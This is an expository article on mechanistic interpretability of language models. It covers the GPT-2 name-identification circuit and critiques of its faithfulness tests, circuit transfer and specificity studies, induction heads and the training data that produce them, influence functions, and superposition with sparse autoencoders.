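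The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average they put 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name and multiplied it by the matrices a name mover would apply. For all three heads, the same name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to just as reliably. The researchers guess that these heads make the network's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

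### How the network avoids "John"

The S-inhibition heads could pass on the name to avoid or its position. To find out, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these four heads with their output on altered sentences. For instance, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the same name to avoid but moves its first occurrence to where "Mary" was. The table gives the logit difference for each combination of signals.

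| | Position correct | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Name correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position and name signals each count as 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and a random name counts as 0. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals inverted, the network prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". Inverting the signals gives better evidence than ablating the heads, which would show only that the heads are needed. The position signal seems to be relative, because lengthening the opening while keeping the distance between the two "Johns" did not change the logit difference.

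The researchers traced the position signal back to the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position information in those heads' output had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now supplied the right name. The researchers labelled eight of them backup name movers, using an effect of 2% as an admittedly arbitrary cutoff. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend to both names equally and copy both, and the last two mainly track the subject. One of the negative name movers also began to raise the right name's score instead of lowering it.

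This redundancy emerged during training. Wang and colleagues suspect it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any one of them, but they did not test this.

Backup heads are a serious problem for any method that identifies important parts by removing them, because a head can do most of a job in the intact network and still seem dispensable. They also make it unclear what the circuit should include. The backup heads contribute little to the normal computation, but an explanation that omits them would wrongly predict that the network fails without its name movers.

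### What the original tests found

With only the 26 heads working normally, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full network's 3.56. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, came within 0.1 of the full network, so it was the better circuit if judged only by faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because it was more complete. When they removed random sets of heads or a whole group at a time from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the network's, whereas the 13-head circuit's fell well below it. But when they searched for the sets that would widen the gap most, adding one head at a time, they found some that left the larger circuit and the network as much as 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The network evidently has some way of doing the task that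 the circuit lacks. The 13-head circuit did about equally badly on this test. The damaging sets mixed heads from several groups in no pattern the researchers could interpret.

The minimality results were better. For every head in the circuit, the researchers found a set of other heads such that, with those removed, also removing that head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This rules out irrelevant heads, although 1% is a small effect.

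Wang and colleagues measured all these figures with the MLP blocks running. Removing any one block except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the network unable to do the task. They did not investigate what the blocks contribute or explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads move names and positions, but it depends on other computation that nobody had explained.

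If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the account claims, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives her something. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account does not cover.

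### The same circuit under other tests

The 87% figure comes from one way of running the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tested the same circuit with varied procedures.

The largest problem is that Wang and colleagues described which heads send information to which others, but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. A head in the circuit could therefore still influence parts it wasn't supposed to reach. Ablating every connection outside the circuit matches their hypothesis more closely. At the token positions they specified, this gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full network did. The omitted connections must on balance work against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for this.

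Other changes also moved the score:

- Replacing activations with those from another sentence, in place of an average, lowered it. The difference was statistically significant when ablating heads but not when ablating connections.
- Ablating heads at every token position, without sparing the positions named in the circuit, lowered it.
- Computing the averages from more sentences raised it. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.
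- Sentences that mention the subject first scored higher than those that mention the indirect object first.

The circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged across sentences. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues would average first and then divide, which gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence (75% and 150%) and then averaging gives 112.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

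The variation between sentences is more worrying than any of these choices, because it remains whichever method is used. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably on sentences where the full network hardly preferred either name. The circuit matches the network on average partly because overshoots and shortfalls cancel out. An explanation of how GPT-2 completes these sentences should work on most of them individually.

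Even complete knowledge of a network's algorithm does not determine a single correct circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a program instead of training. One of them reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so it seems irrelevant. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether supplying the position counts as part of the task. In an earlier comparison, three automatic search methods had apparently failed to find the true circuit, but the answer key was based on zero ablation while the methods used replacement values.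 With a matching answer key and a search over individual connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

### Other wordings of the same task

A single circuit might cover only the templates the researchers used, rather than the whole task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote seven variants of the name task. Some changed the order in which the two names first appear. Others added a third person, used the passive voice, replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", or inserted a clause that mentions "Mary" again.

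For each variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts using EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), an automatic method that estimates all the patching effects at once. They kept the top 5% of connections and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from comparable ones. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it performed worse on another variant's prompts than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain.

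In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of variants transferred in only one direction and one pair transferred in neither. The full study covered 136 pairs across four tasks and three models, of which 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

The seven complete failures are the best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for one task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, since one variant's mechanism may contain the other's. Some of the GPT-2 results may also reflect the model's poor performance on certain variants. It got only 60.8% right with three people and 68.4% with the repeated "Mary", compared with about 99% on the standard sentences. The drop with the repeated "Mary" resembles the weakness that Wang and colleagues had predicted. Rai and colleagues tested circuits that they had found automatically, so their results do not directly refute the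 26-head circuit, but they do undermine the assumption that "indirect object identification" is a single computation.

A researcher who sees only a circuit's faithfulness scores could mistake two mechanisms for one. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit found on the box questions alone scored 0.60 on those but 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit mostly combined the connections of these two circuits, and only 2% of its connections came from neither.

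They propose grouping the examples by which connections seem to matter, then searching for circuits. This separated the two variants in all seven cases of complete failure. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits did not differ more consistently than circuits from a random split, so the method detects large differences in mechanism better than small ones. It also relies on the same estimated scores as the search.

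Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) had met a similar limit in a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, they studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and related techniques still worked at that size, and the team used them to find a small set of heads and MLP blocks that determine the output. Some of these heads attend to the letter of the right answer. Working out what they compute in general was much harder. The team could greatly compress the vectors that these heads use to find the letter without hurting performance, and the compressed vectors seemed to encode an item's place in a list, such as "second". But when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random labels, this account explained only part of what the heads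 did.

### Whether circuits recur and whether they are specific

A circuit might also not be particular to its task. If the same parts appear in the circuit for every task, removing them will damage all the tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore measured two further properties. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

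They used five models with two to four billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks:

- two-digit addition
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- the name task
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- an easy set of multiple-choice school science questions
- a harder set from the same source

The circuit search used two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both compare a prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. They multiply the change in each unit's activation by an estimate of how sensitive the right answer's score is to that activation. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. RelP computes it in a single pass, using modified rules for tracing influence back through the layers.

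The units were either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of all units that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They then set the units in the task's circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 new examples.

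| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Damage beyond a random set | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Reuse is the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, and the table gives the median. The second row is the extra accuracy lost compared with removing a random set of the same size, as a share of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

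Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing the circuit for answering science questions would, on average, damage addition nearly as much as removing the addition circuit. A researcher who removed only the addition circuit and saw addition fail would therefore have learned little about addition. Necessity tests do not detect this problem because they only involve removing the circuit for the task being tested.

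Neuron circuits have the opposite weakness. Removing one does selective damage, so it contains something particular to the task. But with a reuse of 4%, the task's circuit leaves out nearly all the neurons that matter on any given example, so it is not a general description of how the model does the task.

The name task is an exception at the neuron level, because removing its circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani's follow-up on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They used features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Removing the 256 features shared by most examples again left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine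 the name differ from sentence to sentence. If so, a search for features the examples have in common would miss the ones that determine the name.

### When the search method matters more than the task

The circuits also depend heavily on how researchers look for them. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In these comparisons, the search method was therefore a better guide to a circuit's parts than the task was. Both methods still found the same contrast between components and neurons, so that result is more secure than any particular list of parts.

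Part of the explanation is that EAP-IG favours MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. A circuit made of the top 10% has about 24 components, and MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the circuits. Any two tasks will therefore have nearly the same circuit, and too few MLP blocks remain outside it to form a random set with the same mix of components. Both problems are less severe in the Llama models, whose circuits were at least half attention heads, but the specificity gap was close to zero there too.

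Splitting the circuits into shared and exclusive parts revealed little that was specific to one task. On every task except addition, removing the parts common to two circuits did the most damage. Removing the parts exclusive to one circuit generally hurt other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task, or more. Removing the parts exclusive to the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

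In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to whatever carries the task, such as the digits in addition or the names in the name task, which suggests that the shared components are general-purpose. Li and Subramani add that reusable operations could help a model handle new tasks. Earlier, in 2024, Merullo and colleagues reported that the name circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects, and took this as evidence that the two tasks use a shared algorithm. Overlap alone cannot show this if unrelated tasks also share most of their components.

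The contrast between components and neurons held when Li and Subramani used averages instead of zeros, and sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where they tried them. They note that none of the tasks requires a long answer or several steps of reasoning, and that the results might change in models with more than four billion weights, which may have room for a separate, stable circuit for each task. They also note that the low necessity on logical expressions means little for the weaker models, which were not far above chance to begin with.

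## Induction heads: a circuit and the training data that produced it

Four of the heads in GPT-2's name circuit were induction heads. These help with any text that repeats itself, so GPT-2 presumably did not learn them specifically for sentences about Mary and John. If a passage contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the score for "B". Because the circuit is simple and appears at a fairly definite moment in training, researchers have used it to study how a network acquires a circuit, a question most circuit work leaves out.

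### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a model reads the four tokens "plum cart nine plum". The words are unrelated, so only the repetition suggests that "cart" comes next. The circuit needs two heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and adds a record of that token to the residual stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head is at the second "plum". Its query amounts to "which position comes after 'plum'?", and it compares this with the records the first head left.
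3. The record at "cart" matches, so the head attends there, copies the token it finds and raises the logit of "cart".

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | none |
| 2 | cart | plum |
| 3 | nine | cart |
| 4 | plum | nine |

If the match at position 2 gives an attention score of 5 and the other three positions score 0, the head puts e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of its attention on "cart". Without the records, the head could still find the earlier "plum" but could not look for what followed it.

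The circuit should work on sequences the model has never seen, so researchers test it on random ones. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) repeated a random string of 8 to 20 tokens once and measured how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the token that followed it in the first. A perfect induction head would score 1. This score measures only where the head attends, so they also removed the head and measured how far the correct token's logit fell. The two measures rose together during training.

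### The claim that induction heads drive learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt and apply it without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads may be the main mechanism behind this ability in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start.

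"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six lines of evidence that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers. Early in training, induction heads form during a short period in which the model also gains most of its in-context learning ability. When a change to the architecture affects whether or when induction heads form, the gain in in-context learning changes correspondingly. Knocking out induction heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning. The other three lines of evidence extend the claim from literal copying in small models to more abstract patterns and larger models.

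These arguments differ in strength. When two things appear together in training, that is only a correlation, since a third change could have caused both. The architecture and knock-out experiments are better evidence because they are interventions, but the knock-outs covered only small models. For large models, the case rested mostly on correlations and on training curves that resembled those of small models. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is stronger for small models.

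The measure is also very broad. A late token may be easier to predict because a name has already appeared or because the topic is now clear, and neither has much to do with learning a task from examples.

### A lookup by meaning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a narrower ability. Its prompts contain up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. Complaints might be labelled "bar" and compliments "foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. Since the labels are arbitrary, the model cannot have learned the answer in training. Gao and Gao worked out the circuit mainly in Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, and repeated the main experiments in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

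Literal copying does not solve this task, because the final sentence is new. According to Gao and Gao, the model does something similar with the meaning of the sentences:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to its sentence and record the sentence's class (complaint or compliment) at the label.
2. At the final arrow, the model works out the class of the new sentence.
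3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers look for labels whose recorded class matches, and copy those labels.

The readers are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a token. In an attention head, the key determines whether a position gets attention, and the value is what the head copies from it. The recorded class should therefore act through the keys, and the label's identity through the values. Gao and Gao tested this by altering the prompt and patching only the keys or only the values at the labels. The table shows the results for eight readers in Qwen. The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the model assigns the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

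| Change to the prompt | Total effect on the margin | Through these readers' keys | Through their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08, so hardly anything about the sentence except its class affects the answer.

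Two further groups of heads control the lookup. Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice, and their signal helps to switch the readers on, a mechanism Gao and Gao call the gate. When no label repeats, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The other group, 24 "brake" heads, lowers the score of the most recent label. Removing them nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards the last label.

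The circuit supports part of the 2022 claim, because matching and then copying does underlie this kind of learning. But the heads researchers identify as induction heads may not be the ones that perform this operation. When Gao and Gao removed the sixteen heads in Llama that scored highest on a standard induction test, the margin rose by about one nat, because those heads had been keeping the readers inactive.

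### Why 189 heads outdo the whole model

To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept a chosen set of heads running and replaced every other head's output with its output on another prompt of the same kind. They did this only at the final arrow. The model recorded classes at the labels normally, so the test covers only the lookup, not the earlier storage. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads. The table gives the resulting margins for labels that were either symbols such as "foo" or rare words such as "quil".

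| Heads kept at the final arrow | Symbols | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| The circuit of 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| The circuit of 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin, but the figures in the table give 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. Replacing the other heads' output with an average instead gives 60% and 77%. The score depends on the replacement value, as it does for the name circuit in GPT-2. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads. An early version of their test made the circuit look much better than it was because it took the replacement from the same prompt with different labels.

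The larger circuit came from another version of the task, in which the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food". The original heads explained less of the behaviour there, so Gao and Gao removed other heads one at a time to see which mattered, and added 110 of them to the circuit.

With these 189 heads alone, the model's margin in favour of the right answer is more than double its margin with all heads, because the heads left out of the upper layers mostly reduce it. Removing those in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40 for symbols and 0.99 for rare words, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That seems too generous, since heads that reduce the margin also help to determine the behaviour, and a circuit without them does not match the full network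 very closely.

There is better evidence that the circuit includes all the heads that help. In a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers had trained further to follow instructions, removing the same 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 for symbols and 1.00 for rare words. Removing every head at that position lowered it by almost the same amounts, 0.60 and 1.00, so there seem to be no backup heads outside the circuit that can do the lookup.

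### Why no single reader is necessary

Removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, whereas removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Removing any one reader lowered it by at most 0.09, so the circuit fails the usual test of minimality. Wang and colleagues used a more lenient version of the test on GPT-2, removing certain other heads first. Gao and Gao did not run that version.

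They explain that each head's output is too weak. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer. When the final sentence changes from one class to the other, the margin shifts by 1.33 nats. A single head can shift it by at most 0.4, by going from 0.2 in favour of one label to 0.2 in favour of the other, so at least four heads must contribute. In practice, 14 heads accounted for half of the shift and 46 for 80%.

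Gao and Gao tested whether three of the twenty readers could replace the rest if their output was amplified. Removing the other seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89 on rare-word labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced this loss only to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight made the loss worse. The other readers must therefore supply information that these three lack, not just more output. Gao and Gao say they do not know why training spread the work across so many readers.

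The general scheme was the same in all three models, and in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, though the heads that fill each role differ between model families. The account covers only two classes and short sentences. It includes a formula that predicts how much attention each reader gives to the matching labels. Gao and Gao fitted this formula to prompts with twelve examples. It still worked when each class had a single example, but it failed on prompts with eighteen examples.

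### A sudden appearance in training

None of this explains where the circuit came from. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. To find out, researchers have to look at the model's training.

Researchers usually recognise that induction heads have formed by a sharp rise in the heads' score. Chen and colleagues tracked this score in Pythia, a family of open models that researchers can retrain on the same data in the same order. The team retrained four of these models, with 14 to 160 million weights, and saved copies much more often than the original developers had. In the smallest model, the score rose steeply between about step 1,200 and step 2,000 and then levelled off.

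The parts of the larger circuit appear one after another during training. Gao and Gao tested saved copies of two OLMo-2 models, with one and seven billion weights. Both could copy a repeated label at the earliest stage tested. The smaller model learned to hold back from copying when no label repeated between 315 and 839 billion tokens into training, while the larger one already did so at 42 billion. The last ability to appear was looking up a label by class, which the larger model could do by 630 billion tokens and the smaller one never learned. Gao and Gao point out that a model can hardly learn when to hold back from copying before it can copy. The evidence is fairly thin because they used only thirty prompts for each of five or six saved copies per model.

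A score can rise suddenly even when the cause is gradual. In the modular addition network, test accuracy jumped after the general circuit had been forming for thousands of epochs. For induction heads, the obvious possible explanation is that the model trained on a particular batch of text at the right moment. Testing this requires a way to connect a head to individual training examples.

### What an influence function approximates

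The most direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Doing this for each of a million examples is infeasible. An influence function estimates the result without retraining.

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over all examples. We now give one example, z, slightly more weight in that average, and let the best weights shift accordingly. The influence of z on some measure f, such as the score of a head, is the rate at which f changes as the extra weight on z grows from zero:

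influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula has three ingredients:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. It gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest, so with the minus sign it points towards learning z.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ. Multiplying by its inverse allows for the resistance of the other examples, because the weights move less in directions where moving would raise the average loss steeply.
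- ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the measure, or how f responds to a small change in each weight.

A positive influence means that more weight on z would raise f.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is its guess at a number, and is trained on the examples 1, 2 and 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the best guess is the average, 3. If f is the guess itself, then H is 1, the gradient of the loss on the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the influence of that example is 3. Each example has a weight of one third in the average, so removing it changes its weight by −1/3. The influence function therefore predicts that the guess will fall by 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The prediction is off because the formula is exact only for very small changes in weight, and removing a third of the data is a large change.

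The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. These assumptions are doubtful for a language model that is still learning a circuit. The model's Hessian is also far too large to compute. A single layer that turns 128 numbers into 128 others has 16,384 weights, and its Hessian has 268 million entries. Researchers instead use an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds each layer's Hessian from two much smaller matrices. It therefore seems best to treat influence scores as a way to choose which examples to test by retraining.

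### Removing and repeating the influential examples

Chen and colleagues adapted the method to single heads and then did the retraining. They defined f as how strongly an induction head raises the logit of the right token on repeated random sequences. They restricted the gradients and the Hessian to the head's own weights, which reduces the computation but misses indirect effects. A training example may get too low a score if it helps mainly by improving the previous-token head, which the induction head depends on.

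In the smallest Pythia model they scored all 1,024,000 training examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, and selected the 100,000 with the highest influence on its strongest induction head. They then retrained the model in two ways:

- When they prevented the selected examples from changing the weights, the head appeared later or more weakly.
- When they inserted extra copies of the examples, it appeared sooner.

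Removing or adding the same number of random examples made almost no difference. The results were similar for all four model sizes and for previous-token heads. These results are much better evidence than the influence scores alone, because they do not depend on the assumptions behind the formula.

Many of the most influential examples look like junk: XML files with long encoded strings, database tables, LaTeX, program code, and strings such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. They all contain patterns that recur at a distance, which is where an induction head is useful. Something beyond simple repetition also matters. Chen and colleagues tested control examples that matched the selected ones in their repeated two- and three-token sequences, subject area and predictability, and these sped up the head's formation less than the selected examples did.

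They also had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the top 2,000 examples and write programs that generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the training period by 10% to 16% in the four models. In the largest model, patterns from the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for the largest model's own patterns, which suggests that similar data produces the circuit in models of different sizes.

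The selected examples were spread evenly over the whole period rather than concentrated around the moment when the head appeared, and examples from before or after the sharp rise were about as effective as those from during it. The head kept developing even when Chen and colleagues prevented 95% of the examples from affecting the weights. They conclude that evidence for the circuit accumulates steadily until the score jumps, and that the influential examples make the jump happen sooner. These results rule out a special batch of text as the cause, but they do not explain why steady accumulation leads to a jump.

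Models trained with and without the selected examples also ended up with similar scores. Chen and colleagues describe the examples as necessary for the circuit to develop, but the results show only that the examples affect how fast it develops. The circuit seems to come from the training data as a whole, which contains repetition nearly everywhere.

The training data also doesn't seem to determine which head becomes an induction head. Examples selected for one induction head affected the others too. In the largest of the four models, changing the data weakened one induction head considerably while others grew stronger.

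The experiments also bear on the 2022 claim linking induction heads to in-context learning. In-context learning got worse when Chen and colleagues delayed the formation of induction heads and improved when they sped it up. They call this direct causal evidence for the link. But they changed the training data, not the heads themselves, and text full of long-range repetition could also improve the use of context in some other way. They acknowledge that such confounding is possible. The largest model they retrained had 160 million weights. For OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion weights, they had the resources only to list the influential examples. These again contained repetition, but of a more abstract kind, such as lists of months with figures and repeated phrase templates.

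### Why training chose this solution

We can know what a circuit computes and which data helped produce it without knowing why training led to that circuit rather than another solution. Gao and Gao, for example, set the weights of a small three-layer transformer by hand so that it contained their circuit. The model behaved as the account predicts, which shows that the circuit's parts are sufficient for the lookup. However, Gao and Gao point out that this cannot show that training would produce those parts.

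The architecture determines part of the circuit. An attention head's weights across all positions must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when it has nothing to look up. Gao and Gao therefore expect any transformer that does this task to have some position that receives the unused attention. Training determines the rest, such as which heads read the labels and how strong the gate is.

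Chen and colleagues found that the training examples that favoured the induction circuit outweighed those that opposed it throughout its formation. The circuit lowers the loss on so much ordinary text that training pushes towards it almost all the time. This explains why some mechanism for repeating sequences is useful, but not why a model would learn the two-head circuit rather than another mechanism. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kawata and colleagues that does compare alternatives, using synthetic data to connect the diversity of the training data to whether a transformer learns a shortcut or an induction head.

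In the clearest test of this kind, Gao and Gao trained transformers with 3.4 million weights from scratch on an artificial version of the labelling task. In some runs, half the prompts had repeated labels and half had none. In others, every prompt had repeated labels. The models learned to look up labels by class, but none developed a gate. In hindsight this made sense, because looking up the label was always the right thing to do in these data.

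They then changed the mixture so that, whenever no label repeated, the correct answer was a random new label that could no longer be looked up in the prompt. Four of the five models learned the task, and all four developed an internal signal that distinguished prompts with repeats from those without. The models' poor performance on prompts without repeats was expected because the answers were unpredictable, so changing the signal directly was a more informative test. In two of the models, pushing it towards "no repeats" on a prompt that did have them cut the margin from about 9 nats to about 1, while a random change of the same size left it at 7.0 and 5.8 respectively. In the other two, the same push had little more effect than a random change.

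This experiment varies the training data and shows that one part of the circuit appears only when it improves predictions on that data. It therefore explains a circuit's origin better than a list of influential examples does. It is plausible that language models have a gate for the same reason, but nobody has retrained one without the text in which needless copying causes errors. Gao and Gao made a similar guess about the brakes, expecting them to strengthen with further training on prompts with many examples, where a bias towards the latest label does more harm. After 400 steps, the brakes were no stronger than after the same amount of training on prompts with few examples, and their origin is still unknown.

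## Can single neurons be read? The dispute over the units of explanation

The circuits for names and repeated sequences consist of attention heads. Researchers need a smaller unit to explain the MLP blocks. The neuron is the obvious candidate, but for several years most of the field thought neurons were too muddled to interpret, partly because of one neuron in an image-recognition network.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a network Google built in 2014. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. If most neurons are polysemantic, researchers can learn little about what the network is computing from a list of its active neurons.

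*Zoom In* also reported that InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer but in the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This looked like evidence that training favours putting unrelated features in the same neurons. The paper therefore defined a feature as a direction in activation space, although it often discussed single neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

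The superposition hypothesis explains why training might produce neurons that respond to several unrelated features. A layer with 1,000 neurons can represent many more than 1,000 features if the features share neurons instead of each having its own, but sharing causes some interference between features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features: cat, car and tree. It can give them directions 120° apart, where the two coordinates are the activations of the two neurons:

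- cat = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now responds positively to cats and negatively to cars and trees, so it has no single meaning. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the feature's coordinate for that neuron and adding the results.

| What is in the picture | Cat reading | Car reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
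| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat, car and tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 readings in the first row are interference, and setting negative numbers to zero removes them. When two features are present, their readings fall to half their proper strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the layer's output is the same as for an empty picture.

The arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 1% of the pictures that contain any of them contain two or more, but if each appears in half of all pictures, then half of all pictures contain two or more.

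Packing more features into the same neurons can cause worse errors. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that represent five concepts, so that "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the five features are unit vectors spaced 72° apart, the sum of two that are not neighbours points exactly at the feature between them. Projecting that sum onto each direction gives 0.62 for the absent feature and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present.

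Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many directions that hardly overlap. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT examined the output layers of four families of open language models, ranging from roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, they found that every token has its own vector, and that these vectors overlap less in wider models, in inverse proportion to their width. This is good evidence of superposition in the vectors that represent tokens, but it does not show that the neurons inside the MLP blocks are mixed, and much of the later dispute concerns those neurons.

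### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network trained for this purpose. It takes a vector of activations x, computes a much longer list of feature activations f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

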